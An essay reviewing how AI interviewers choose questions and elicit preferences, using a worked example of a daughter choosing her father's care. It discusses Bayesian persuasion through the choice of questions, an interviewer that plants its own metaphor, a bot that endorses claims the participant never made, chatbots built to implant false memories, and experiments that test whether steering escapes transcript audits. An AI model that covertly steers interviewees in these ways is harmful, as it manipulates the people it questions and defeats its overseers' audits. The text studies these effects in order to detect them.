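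A second formula scores a question by how much the answer should improve a decision. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, starts with a fixed set of decisions a system could make for someone. If P stands for the system's beliefs about what she wants, MEU(P) is the expected utility of the decision that looks best under those beliefs. The expected value of information is

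EVOI(q) = Σ P(a | q) × MEU(P_a) − MEU(P)

where P_a stands for the system's beliefs after answer a. A question is worth asking only if this value exceeds its cost, which includes the effort of answering it.

Suppose there are two nursing homes, an expensive one with a nurse on duty all night and a cheap one without. A daughter who puts safety first would rate them 10 and 4, while one who puts cost first would rate them 2 and 8. Before the assistant asks anything, each home has an expected score of 6. If it asks her about paying more and follows her answer, the expected score rises to 8.1, so the question is worth 2.1 points. If the cheap home then has no beds left, the question still yields 0.40 bits of information about her priorities but is worth nothing, because the assistant will recommend the expensive home whatever she says.

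This is a better guide for a daughter with little time, but it gives a lot of power to whoever lists the options. If an operator lists only those two homes, and her love of her father's garden wouldn't affect how she rates them, every question about the garden has a value of zero. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied questions that ask someone to pick a favourite from a set of products. They found that, under very general assumptions, the most valuable set to ask about is also the best set to recommend. So when a system chooses the most valuable question of this kind, it also chooses what to recommend to her.

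Boutilier also shows that an asker who values questions one at a time can miss useful ones. Suppose care at home would work only if the father accepts a night carer and a neighbour agrees to keep a key, each of which has an independent 50% chance. Care at home scores 10 if both happen and 0 otherwise, while a nursing home scores 6. One "yes" raises the expected score of care at home to only 5, so neither question alone can change the recommendation, and each has a value of zero on its own. Asking both raises the expected score by 1, because a quarter of the time the assistant would switch from an option that scores 6 to one that scores 10. An assistant that looked only one question ahead would recommend the nursing home without asking either.

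Boutilier's remedy is to plan the conversation as a whole, assuming that the person's utility function never changes and that she gives wrong answers at a known rate. Both assumptions are doubtful if she is working out some of her preferences as she answers. In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues develop versions that don't need a probabilistic model of preferences and answers. The goal is still the expected gain in the user's utility, so somebody has to decide what counts as a gain.

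### When the list leaves something out

Suppose the daughter cares most about her father's independence. She answers "no" to "Would you pay more for a safer home?" because she doesn't want him in a home at all, and the assistant becomes 89% sure that she cares most about cost. Two more "no" answers to questions with the same probabilities would make it 99.8% sure.

The assistant can't detect this error by checking whether its questions push its beliefs in one direction. It expects to be 82% sure of safety after a "yes" and 11% sure after a "no", which averages to the 50% it started with, as the martingale property requires. But that average relies on the assistant's own forecast of a 55% chance of "yes". If a daughter who values independence says "no" 80% of the time, anyone who knew her could predict that the question would, on average, raise the assistant's belief in cost from 50% to 75%.

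Data from other families might not reveal the problem either. If safety, cost and independence each came first for a third of families, about 57% of answers would be "no", instead of the 45% the assistant expected. The assistant could fully explain the difference by concluding that two thirds of families care most about cost.

A different question would expose the omission, but the formula gives the assistant no reason to ask it. The table shows the expected gain from two questions, assuming that a daughter who puts independence first would say "yes" to the second question 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time.

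| Question | Gain if the list is safety and cost | Gain if the list also includes independence |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you pay more for a safer home?" | 0.40 bits | 0.35 bits |
| "Would you keep him at home even if a nursing home were safer and cheaper?" | 0 bits | 0.48 bits |

With the short list, the second question is like the one about Antarctica. Both kinds of daughter on it would probably say "no", so the assistant expects to learn nothing from asking. The second question is the better one if the assistant uses the longer list.

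Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) notes that conclusions from such a model become unreliable or biased. Choosing questions strategically can make this worse. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) simulates a learner that chooses where to take measurements to estimate a curve. This learner improved faster than one that measured at random points when its model could represent the true curve, but made worse predictions than the random learner when its model allowed only straight lines. An assistant that isn't sure its list is complete therefore has some reason to ask a few questions at random.

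The system could also reserve some probability for "something not on my list". Suppose it gives this possibility 10%, splits the rest between safety and cost, and assumes that a daughter with an unlisted priority is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to any question. It would still ask about paying more first, because that question would gain 0.36 bits, while the question about keeping him at home would gain 0.06. But after two "no" answers, a third question about money would gain 0.044 bits and the question about home would gain 0.051, so the system would switch. This helps only if somebody has put the question about home in the pool.

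The rule for when to stop asking also matters. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that picks questions from a survey of values and stops when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction of the information that the best first question would have provided. If that fraction were a tenth, the care assistant with only safety and cost on its list would stop after two "no" answers, 98% sure of the wrong conclusion. If it had reserved the 10%, it would continue and ask about home.

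### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

The assistant above made an honest mistake, but someone with an interest in the outcome can leave things out on purpose. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much such a person can gain without saying anything false.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, she would acquit all defendants. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead her to convict 30% of them. The prosecutor can't hide results, but he decides how to investigate, including "what questions to ask an expert witness".

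Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best investigation produces incriminating evidence against all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees such evidence, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. So she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% for those 60 defendants and zero for the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with.

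The prosecutor's strategy works because the judge's verdict changes at a threshold. He mixes innocent defendants with those she would be sure are guilty, until she is only just willing to convict. If she could instead set a sentence in proportion to her belief in guilt, and he cared only about the average sentence, no choice of investigation would help him.

An assistant that picks questions could do the same. Suppose a council pays for a nursing home place only when a family's file indicates at least a 50% chance that they want one, and 30% of families do. A nursing-home company runs the assistant that interviews them and must pass on every answer unaltered. The assistant could ask, "Do you want him to move into a nursing home?", but instead it asks, "Would you sleep better if someone were with him at night?" If every family that wants a place says "yes", along with three in seven of the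 others, the council will approve 60% of applications. The question assumes nothing false, and the tactic works even if the council understands exactly what the company is doing. The council could protect itself by choosing the question, or by funding hours of care in proportion to how likely each family is to want them.

Some of the theory's assumptions fit an AI interviewer badly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, whereas a council or a daughter seldom knows which questions a company tried and dropped. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication with a rational judge would gain the prosecutor more, so 60% is a ceiling under those conditions. A council that took every "yes" at face value might approve every application, because the company could find a question that everybody answers "yes" to.

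The prosecutor also has to choose his investigation in advance, while an assistant can choose each question after hearing the last answer. This difference matters less than it seems, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a prosecutor who used his best investigation would never want more evidence, whatever the result.

A company and a council may also start with different beliefs about families. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* extends the theory to people who start out disagreeing. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) covers a prosecutor who knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. A company that knows how many families chose a nursing home, but not how many wanted one, is in a similar position. In the LessWrong post *bayesian persuasion*, an economist applies the model to persuasive AI but doubts that anyone could define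 the set of possible states of the world in most real cases. To do so, an interviewer would have to list everything a daughter might care about.

The biggest difference is that a defendant's guilt is fixed before the investigation starts, whereas a question about nights might lead the daughter to want something she had not wanted before. So the theory describes how questions can steer the council's beliefs about her, but not how they might change what she wants.

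### Whether open questions avoid the problem

The question "Would you pay more for a safer home?" doesn't let the daughter mention independence, but "What matters to you here?" lets her bring it up. An asker could therefore rely less on the list by asking open questions, so that people can supply what the list left out.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their method, GATE, a language model interviews someone for five minutes and then uses the transcript to predict her judgments about new cases. They ran it with GPT-4 on 388 people, across three tasks: predicting which of 16 news articles a person would want to read, in which of 28 scenarios she thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which of 54 strings of text she thought looked like valid email addresses.

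GPT-4 asked some people open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and gave a third group example cases to judge. For comparison, other people wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the news task, Li and colleagues also compared GATE with two methods in which people rated real articles, chosen either at random or to cover a variety of subjects. They scored each method by the probability that GPT-4 assigned to a person's actual answers, and gave extra credit for improvement early in the five minutes.

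Open questions beat every alternative to GATE on news articles and email addresses, but only matched the written paragraphs on the ethics of stealing bread. People generally found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding. They also said the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of. GATE's advantage was less clear on other measures. When Li and colleagues compared only the predictions made after the full five minutes, GATE was usually still ahead, but not always by a statistically significant margin.

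The bread task matters most here because it was the only one about values. Its result may mean that people can explain their moral views just as well without an interviewer, in which case the simplest way to avoid choosing questions is to ask the daughter to write a paragraph. But each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest advantage from interviewing. Li and colleagues also call the task very simplistic. Someone who can explain in five minutes when a starving person may take bread might not do as well with a decision about her father.

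They also checked whether the interviews had changed people's views. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said "yes" after an interview with the share who said "yes" after writing a paragraph. The two were generally close, which is encouraging evidence that the questions did not steer people. But with 30 people writing paragraphs about bread, a shift of ten percentage points on one scenario could easily go unnoticed, and shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

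Open questions still required a choice of topic. For the news task, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to "go for breadth rather than depth" and to keep probing for other interests, but they did not include this in their instructions for the bread task. One of the model's open questions was about what hobbies people enjoyed and why these captivated them, which made hobbies the topic and presupposed some enthusiasm. People could decline to answer a question, but they were asked not to put their own questions to the chatbot because it couldn't respond.

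The researchers' choices also affected the scores. They wrote the bread scenarios, drawing on several schools of moral philosophy and on animal welfare. A question about animals could therefore get credit, but a question about a topic the scenarios left out could not, no matter how much a participant cared about it. Another team with different scenarios might have ranked the methods differently.

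### Letting a language model write the list

Researchers have also tried using a language model to suggest what people might care about and a formula to choose the questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, OPEN, which builds on an early version of GATE. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter in choosing a news article, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A statistical model then finds the pair of options, each with two features, whose comparison should yield the most information, and GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question.

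Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news recommendations with about 40 people in each group. Its questions led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 chose by itself. Given the same questions and answers, the statistical model also predicted people's choices better than the language model did. So the formula helps, at least when the list suits the task.

But GPT-4 ranks the features before the person has said anything, and the ranking affects which questions she gets. OPEN assumes that people differ more on the features GPT-4 ranks highly, which makes questions about those features look more informative. If a care assistant used the same method and ranked safety first and gardens tenth, the daughter would tend to get questions about safety.

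BED-LLM has the language model generate both the possibilities and the questions. Choudhury and colleagues found that a model's guesses are typically overconfident and cover only a few possibilities, even with careful prompting. They therefore ask it for varied batches of guesses, discard those that conflict with earlier answers, and treat the rest as equally likely. Across various models and versions of 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask good questions. A player who has overlooked the right person finds out at the end of the game, which doesn't happen in an interview about values.

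A current language model would almost certainly list independence among the things families care about, so the worked example leaves out something more obvious than a real model would. A model is less likely to list the promise this daughter made to her father or her habit of planning around her brother, which are also the things another family's answers are least likely to suggest.

Language models also differ in which questions they rate as worth asking. De Lima and Yang asked 11 freely available models whether each of 142 short arguments about public controversies was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. Most correlations between the models' scores fell between 0.20 and 0.60. Every model gave a high score to an argument about multi-party politics when the topic was whether to adopt a multi-party system. When the topic was whether to oppose collectivism, two Llama models and a Gemma model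 scored the same argument at 0.97 or above, while three Qwen models scored it at about zero. The study probably overstates how much models would differ in an interview about one family, because most pairings matched an argument with a topic it had little to do with. The scores are also probabilities of answering "yes", which may mean different things in different models. Even so, a company that replaces the model behind its assistant may change what the assistant asks about without anyone deciding to.

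Other recent methods save people effort but could miss some of what they value. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) chooses questions about a group's preferences by expected information gain, adjusted for the chance that people will respond. This avoids wasting questions, but if families often skip questions about guilt or money, a system using the method would ask fewer of those questions. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models an assistant that asks about some features of what a user wants and guesses the rest. It assumes the assistant knows how preferences are distributed across users. The guesses will tend to be wrong for people with unusual preferences, who therefore have the most reason to want to be asked.

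### Questions chosen by opponents

An asker needs some idea of what is worth knowing to choose useful questions, because both formulas return zero for anything outside the list. But the choice can still be impartial between particular parties, as a jury is when neither side picks it alone. Researchers could test how close an assistant comes to this kind of impartiality.

Researchers could begin with a pool of 200 questions about care, after raters had removed any that were leading. A nursing-home company and a home-care agency would each choose the ten they thought most likely to bring them customers. The researchers would select a third set of ten using the expected-value formula and draw a fourth at random. They would then randomly assign 400 families to each set and record which kind of care each family chose. As in De Lima and Yang's simulation, only the selection of questions would vary.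 With groups of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points between two sets in the share of families choosing home care.

If families made much the same choices however hard the company and the agency tried to sway them, the choice of questions would matter little, and the defenders of good technique would have a strong case. If 60% chose a nursing home after the company's questions and 35% after the agency's, the wording rules would have failed to prevent a large effect. The next thing to check would be whether the formula's questions produced a figure between those two or close to one of them.

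Choosing a question midway between the two sides would not be enough to make it impartial, because opponents can share a blind spot. Both businesses sell care, so neither gains by asking whether a grab rail and a neighbour with a key would do. The experiment would need a third party that benefits when families buy less, such as an insurer. But the insurer would have its own reasons to avoid some questions, including ones about exhausted relatives.

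The parties could also help decide what counts as useful. Each would write 20 decisions that it thought a good interview should make predictable, whereas in GATE one team wrote all the test cases. Suppose a language model read families' answers to the formula's ten questions and could then predict 80% of their decisions in the company's cases, but only 60% in the agency's. If the answers to the agency's own questions raised the 60% to 80%, the formula's list had left out something the agency knew to ask about, and researchers could compare the two sets of questions to find it.

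## Whether AI interviewers lead the people they question

An AI interviewer makes up its follow-up questions during the conversation, so nobody can vet most of what it asks in advance, as raters could with a pool of 200 questions before an experiment. To find out whether it leads people, researchers have to look at what it asked or how people answered.

One way to test whether a question leads people is to randomly assign them one of two wordings, as Pew did with its questions on assisted dying. This measures the effect of the wording directly, but researchers have to write both versions beforehand. When a model writes a follow-up for one person during an interview, no comparison group hears a different version.

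Rating transcripts with something like the cleanness scale covers those follow-ups, though raters can only guess at a question's effect.

Researchers can also randomly assign people to different interviewers and check whether the answers differ by interviewer. This picks up the effects of everything an interviewer does, including habits that no rater would think to look for. But it needs more than one interviewer, and many AI interview studies use a single model.

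### One interviewer for ten thousand people

Survey researchers measured interviewer effects long before AI interviewers existed. Their measure, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. If people gave the same answers on average no matter who questioned them, ρ would be zero. Leslie Kish found values between 0 and about 0.07 in *Studies of Interviewer Variance for Attitudinal Variables* (1962). Robert Groves and Lou Magilavy found an average of about 0.01 in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (1986).

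A value of 0.01 sounds negligible, but each interviewer talks to many people and may push all their answers the same way. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance of a survey's average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people each interviewer questions. The table applies the formula to a survey of 10,000 people with ρ = 0.01. The last column gives the typical error, in percentage points, for a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers.

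| Interviewers | People per interviewer | Design effect | Interviews that would be as informative if ρ were zero | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 5,025 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.99 | 910 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100.99 | 99 | 5.0 |

An AI model that questions everybody is in the same position as the single interviewer. Sampling error, which depends on who happened to take part, has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01 of the spread of people's answers. The error that everybody shares because they had the same interviewer has a standard deviation of √0.01, or 0.1 of the spread, which is ten times as large. On the yes-or-no question, these standard deviations are half a point and five points.

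A researcher who uses only one interviewer can't detect the five-point error from her own data, because she would need to compare averages across interviewers to estimate ρ, as she could with 100 of them. The usual formula would give her a margin of error of about one point either way. Recruiting four times as many people would halve that margin but leave the five-point error unchanged.

The figure of 0.01 comes from human interviewers, and an AI model might do better or worse. A model doesn't get tired or take a dislike to someone, but it writes many of its own questions. West and colleagues found that letting human interviewers explain questions freely hardly increased the interviewer effect. This is encouraging, but those interviewers were explaining questions that somebody else had written.

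A model also words its questions differently each time, but its slants would cancel out only if they were random. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that wrote ten new opening questions for every participant, one for each of ten psychological domains fixed in its instructions. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, questions from the same domain scored 0.61 with one another and questions from different domains scored 0.34. The study offers this as evidence of stability, which researchers need to compare participants, but stable questions would also repeat any slant with every participant.

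The same study switched AI interviewers between its two groups of participants because the provider withdrew the first model. The first group talked to DeepSeek-R1, and the second talked to its successor, DeepSeek-V4. If the two groups answered differently, the cause could be the new model or the new people. Assigning people to the two models at random would have separated these explanations.

Anthropic has run much larger studies with an interviewer based on Claude. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (2025) reported on interviews with 1,250 professionals about AI in their work, and *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) extended the method to users around the world. With 81,000 people, the sampling error on an evenly divided question is under 0.2 percentage points. If ρ were 0.01, the shared error would still be five points, about 28 times as large.

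The topic adds to the concern, because interviewers tend to have the most influence when the questions touch on who they are. Howard Schuman and Jean Converse found in *The Effects of Black and White Interviewers on Black Responses in 1968* (1971) that black residents of Detroit expressed more trust in white people when a white interviewer asked. Anthropic's participants were telling an AI system what they thought of AI. About 97% of the professionals said the conversation had captured their thoughts well, but like people's approval of their values cards, that doesn't show what they would have said to someone else. Anthropic could find out by having human interviewers, or another company's model, interview a few hundred participants chosen at random.

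### An audit of two AI interviewers

Ratings of transcripts are more favourable to AI interviewers. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), of Stanford University, had two AI systems interview 70 workers in seven professions about how they use AI. Their own system, also called SparkMe, interviewed 35 of the workers, and an existing system, MimiTalk, interviewed the rest.

SparkMe works from a guide of 48 subtopics, but it also looks for relevant themes that the guide left out. Every two turns, a planning program imagines several ways the conversation could continue, predicts the person's answers, and scores each version with

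U = αC − βL + γE

C measures how well the answers cover the guide, L measures the burden the questions place on the person, and E rewards new themes. Researchers set the weight of each with α, β and γ. The formula has no penalty for leading questions, although Anugraha and colleagues say that researchers could add further terms.

To check for leading questions, the researchers had a language model score the interviewers' questions on a five-point version of the cleanness rating. They merged the top three scores, whose criteria they considered very similar, so the highest score became 3. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. If those are averages over questions, at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's scored below 3, or one or two questions in a 40-question interview. The model gave its lowest score to only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's.

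This is good evidence that neither system constantly asks crude leading questions, but weaker evidence about subtle ones. Merging the top scores removes the distinctions that matter most between careful interviewers, such as whether a question repeats the person's own words or brings in the researcher's topic. The judge was also a model that Anugraha and other colleagues had built earlier. The check against human ratings that they describe was for a different automated measure, which scored how well an interview covered its topics.

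Some of the judge's lowest scores are puzzling. One went to a question in which SparkMe said it was interesting that writing prompts had become an important skill for the worker, then asked how this had changed the work and what challenges or benefits it had brought. Anugraha and colleagues think this question hardly leads at all. If they are right, the judge was wrong to mark it down, and it may also miss questions that do lead. Another low score went to MimiTalk's "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" That question is badly leading unless the worker had just said that none were, so a judge has to read the previous answer carefully to score it.

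Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read 20 of the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. Among other things, they rated how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. SparkMe scored 3.75 out of five and MimiTalk 4.20. With so few transcripts, chance could explain the gap. But the experts also wrote that MimiTalk's questions were generally shorter and more neutral, and that some of SparkMe's were wordy, multi-part or "highly framed".

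The same experts thought SparkMe was much better at building on what people said (4.00 against 2.95) and at drawing out detail (3.85 against 2.70). These strengths may be connected to the framing, because an interviewer who follows up on an answer has to decide what was interesting about it. She adds little of her own if she moves on to the next item in the guide. For example, if the daughter says she lies awake, asking "How many bedrooms does the house have?" doesn't impose an interpretation on her remark, because the question isn't about what she said.

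### A metaphor that came from the interviewer

Anugraha and colleagues also tested SparkMe on simulated interviewees, and one exchange they print shows how an interviewer's idea can become the interviewee's answer. The interviewee, a language model playing someone who does legal research, had said that AI's mistakes sometimes prompted it to reconsider its assumptions. SparkMe's planner then predicted how the conversation might go, including an answer in which the interviewee used AI to "stress-test" its own assumptions.

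SparkMe suggested thinking of AI as "a kind of 'stress test' for your own reasoning", then asked how the interviewee designed its interactions to get the most insight from this. The reply began, "I treat AI as a deliberate stress test for my own reasoning".

In the printed exchange, the phrase appears first in the planner's prediction, then in the question, and finally in the answer. The question also presupposes that the interviewee plans these interactions on purpose, and the interviewee then calls the stress test "deliberate". A rater using the cleanness scale would probably call the question strongly leading. Anugraha and colleagues print the exchange to illustrate how planning helps SparkMe find themes that the guide missed.

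If SparkMe's scoring formula gives credit for new themes, SparkMe can earn some by suggesting a theme and getting the person to agree. Nobody designed it to do this, but the score resembles the riggable learning processes that Armstrong and colleagues described, because the interviewer can raise the score through its own questions.

A real lawyer might have answered, "No, I just check the citations." In the main tests, the same model played both interviewer and interviewee, so the two were unusually likely to find the same metaphor natural. The exchange is therefore weak evidence of how often people go along with an interviewer. The 35 interviews with real workers could provide better evidence. Workers in the same professions rated the new themes from those interviews 4.14 out of 5 for relevance, while MimiTalk's interviews produced no new themes. For each theme, a researcher could check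 whether the worker or SparkMe had mentioned it first. If SparkMe usually had, some of the insights were its own rather than ones it drew out of the workers.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes an example with a real person. In the study, 15 students talked aloud to an interviewer running on a 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One student expected companies to use AI to generate data and simulate situations for training new employees. The bot praised these examples and added that AI could speed up learning and improve accuracy, which the student had not claimed. It then asked about the downsides of "that reliance on AI". The student listed some, and the bot told the student they were right.

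Zhang and colleagues distinguish praising someone's contribution from endorsing a position she hasn't settled on. The bot did both, often in the same turn. It agreed with this student's hopes and then with the student's doubts, so it didn't reward one side the way Greenspoon rewarded plural nouns with murmurs. But it added claims of its own. Zhang and colleagues sorted the bot's 428 turns into seven types. Endorsement wasn't one of them, so they can't say exactly how common it was. One student said the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

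The bot also did not always follow its developers' simple instruction to ask one question at a time. Of the turns in which it asked anything, 28.7% contained two or more questions. Newer models may well do better, but a developer who tells a model to ask neutral questions still has to check whether it does.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

Human interviewers lead people too, so a fair test of an AI interviewer compares it with a human one. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer. They analysed 41 interviews about asking for help with academic work, 20 conducted by an AI system and 21 by two trained but non-expert people. Everyone typed into the same chat window, and both kinds of interviewer had the same guide and instructions, including one to avoid leading questions.

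The AI and human interviews took about the same time, with medians of 28.9 and 28.3 minutes. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected about 65% more text. Nearly all answers were on topic in both groups. Answers to the human interviewers were slightly more specific, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.6, but chance could explain the difference. The AI ran on a small model that a university can host itself, so better models might collect even more text.

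None of these measures would detect leading. A student who accepts a false presupposition can still give a long, specific answer that is on topic. Guven and colleagues did not rate the questions for assumptions or test whether the two groups reported different experiences. With about 20 people in each group, such a test could have detected only a large difference. The AI asked about twice as many questions per interview as the humans did, so if it had led people as often per question, it would have led them about twice as often per interview.

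A sample conversation, printed to show the chat window, includes a kind of leading question that the measures miss. Someone says he was about 20 when he started thinking about the green transition, and the interviewer asks which "specific event or experience" at that age had set him thinking. The question presupposes that there was one, though he had given only an age. People who have no such event in mind may pick one that fits. "How did you start thinking about it?" would have let him say that it happened gradually.

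One result may favour AI interviewers. The chat window had a button for skipping a question, which five of the 20 students with the AI interviewer used, 22 times in all, and nobody with a human interviewer did. The students may have skipped questions only because the AI's had become repetitive. But if people find it easier to refuse a machine, they may also find it easier to reject its assumptions, which would give them some protection against being led that they lack in a polite conversation with a person.

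Other comparisons leave the same gap. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) studied interviews in which software designers find out what people want from a product, such as an app for finding apartments. They listed 14 common interviewer mistakes, including using jargon and failing to clarify a vague answer, and asked GPT-4o and a human analyst to write follow-up questions that each avoided a named mistake. Outside raters thought GPT-4o's question avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%).

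The list of mistakes did not include asking a leading question, and no interviewee answered any of the new questions. Avoiding one of the listed mistakes, failing to ask about alternatives, can lower a question's cleanness rating. If the daughter mentions only nursing homes, "Have you thought about a live-in carer?" asks about an alternative but introduces the interviewer's own idea. It may still be the better question, because leaving out an option can also steer her.

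AI interviewers have a clearer advantage when they only have to follow a script. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that none of the three available studies reported an interviewer inventing questions or answer choices, or asking questions out of order. Conrad and Schober found that human interviewers depart from their scripts fairly often. But an interviewer that follows a script faithfully also repeats any flaws in it.

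### Chatbots built to mislead

The best experimental evidence that a chatbot's questions can change what people report comes from chatbots designed to do so. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan, Loftus and colleagues extended Loftus's work on eyewitnesses. They showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery, then questioned most of them using a survey form, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot running on a language model. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One was about a security camera outside the shop where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

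The language-model chatbot also confirmed people's wrong answers and elaborated on them. When people were tested shortly afterwards, it had misled them on about 36% of the critical points. That was 1.7 times the rate for the survey form and more than three times the rate for people who had not answered the misleading questions. A week later, the number of false memories was about the same.

The survey form contained the same misleading questions, so their wording can't explain why the chatbot misled people more. The chatbot's confirmation of their answers probably does. This makes the endorsements Zhang and colleagues observed more worrying, since nobody had told that bot to endorse anything. The comparison is limited because Zhang's bot agreed with opinions about the future, while Chan's confirmed false details of a crime.

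In a later experiment, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read articles. Some then discussed what they had read with a chatbot that slipped in false details, and others read a misleading summary. The conversations produced more false memories than the summary. Both experiments show that a chatbot set up to mislead people can distort their memories. They don't show how often an ordinary interviewer does so by accident, and neither included questions about people's values.

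### Values read from a month of casual chat

If asking people about their values causes problems, an AI system could instead infer those values from ordinary conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried this in *AI and My Values* with 20 people in their twenties. Each person chatted for about a month with a bot called Day, which was instructed to talk like a good friend and bring up new topics. The instructions did not mention values. A language model then read each person's messages and filled in a standard 57-item values questionnaire on that person's behalf. The participants also filled it in themselves.

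The model's scores agreed moderately with those from participants' own questionnaires, with a correlation of about 0.58. On a six-point scale, the model's answer was within one point of the person's own 63.6% of the time, compared with the 44% expected if both answered at random. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued making their own choices and underestimate how much they valued tradition. When participants compared charts of the two sets of scores without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one from their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's.

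Some errors occurred because the model treated participants' silence on a subject as indifference to it. One man rated the importance of his country being secure and stable at 5. The model gave it a 2 on the grounds that he didn't really think about it, but he had never discussed the subject with Day. Another participant gave caring for nature the maximum of 6. The model gave it a 2, although he had talked about meditation and expected the model to connect that with nature.

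The assumptions partly moved from the question to the interpretation of the answer. Nobody asked the first man a loaded question about national security, but the model's interpretation of what he said relied on the assumption that people talk about whatever matters to them. Someone could mention her job every day because it annoys her, and never mention her father's garden because she can't imagine it being gone. Treating silence as indifference is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

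People in this study could see the results, and seeing them could change their answers. When the man who had given national security a 5 read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up his own answer because the explanation was fluent. Asking someone whether a conclusion about her values is right resembles asking a leading question, even if the interviewer did not lead her during the conversation.

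The conversations were also leading in places. In excerpts that Yun and colleagues print, Day tells a participant that years of reading other people have made them lose touch with their own preferences. Elsewhere, it suggests why someone is afraid to hear a partner's praise and asks whether that is part of the reason. A friend might say such things, but when a system later uses the replies as evidence of someone's values, that evidence will partly reflect Day's theories.

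A system can make fewer errors about values a person hasn't mentioned by leaving them blank. It could also use the blanks to decide what to ask about. It would still face the problem of choosing and wording questions, though on fewer topics than in an interview that starts from nothing.

### The same model with opposed goals

None of these studies tests whether a model can steer people toward a particular answer while appearing to ask neutrally. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran a related test in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They had people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions shifted what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. But unlike an interviewer, which only asks questions, the assistant supplied sentences for people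 to use.

To test whether an interviewer leads people, researchers could give the same model opposite goals. One group of participants would talk to a version told that it succeeds when people choose a nursing home, a second to a version told that it succeeds when they choose care at home, and a third to a version with no goal. All three versions would be told to ask only neutral questions and offer no opinions. After ten minutes, everyone would choose between the two arrangements on the same form, which the model had no part in writing. Steering real families this way would be hard to justify, so participants should decide about a fictional father and learn the purpose of the test afterwards.

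The experiment with questions chosen by opponents would test only the selection of questions from a fixed list. In this experiment, the model could also use wording, order, follow-ups and encouragement, and adapt all of them to each person. Detecting a gap of five percentage points between two groups would take about 1,600 people in each. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a free platform that can already assign people at random to different versions of an AI interview, so most of the cost would be paying participants.

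Raters who didn't know the goals would then read the transcripts, score them for cleanness and guess each interviewer's goal. Suppose 60% of people chose a nursing home after talking to one version and 40% after talking to the other. If the raters could usually guess the goal, companies could catch this kind of steering by auditing transcripts. If they guessed no better than chance, a clean transcript would be poor evidence that an interviewer had not steered anyone.

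If the two groups made the same choices, the instruction to be neutral might have worked, or the model might have been unable to persuade anyone in ten minutes. Researchers could find out which by having two more groups talk to versions of the model that are free to argue openly for their goals. If open argument influenced people's choices and the supposedly neutral questions did not, the instruction probably worked.

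Researchers could also use the transcripts to check how much the results depend on how the model interprets them. Each version of the model, and one with no goal, would read every transcript and record what the participant seemed to value. Different records of the same transcript would mean the bias was in the interpretation. If the version with no goal recorded different values for the two groups, the difference was already in the conversations.

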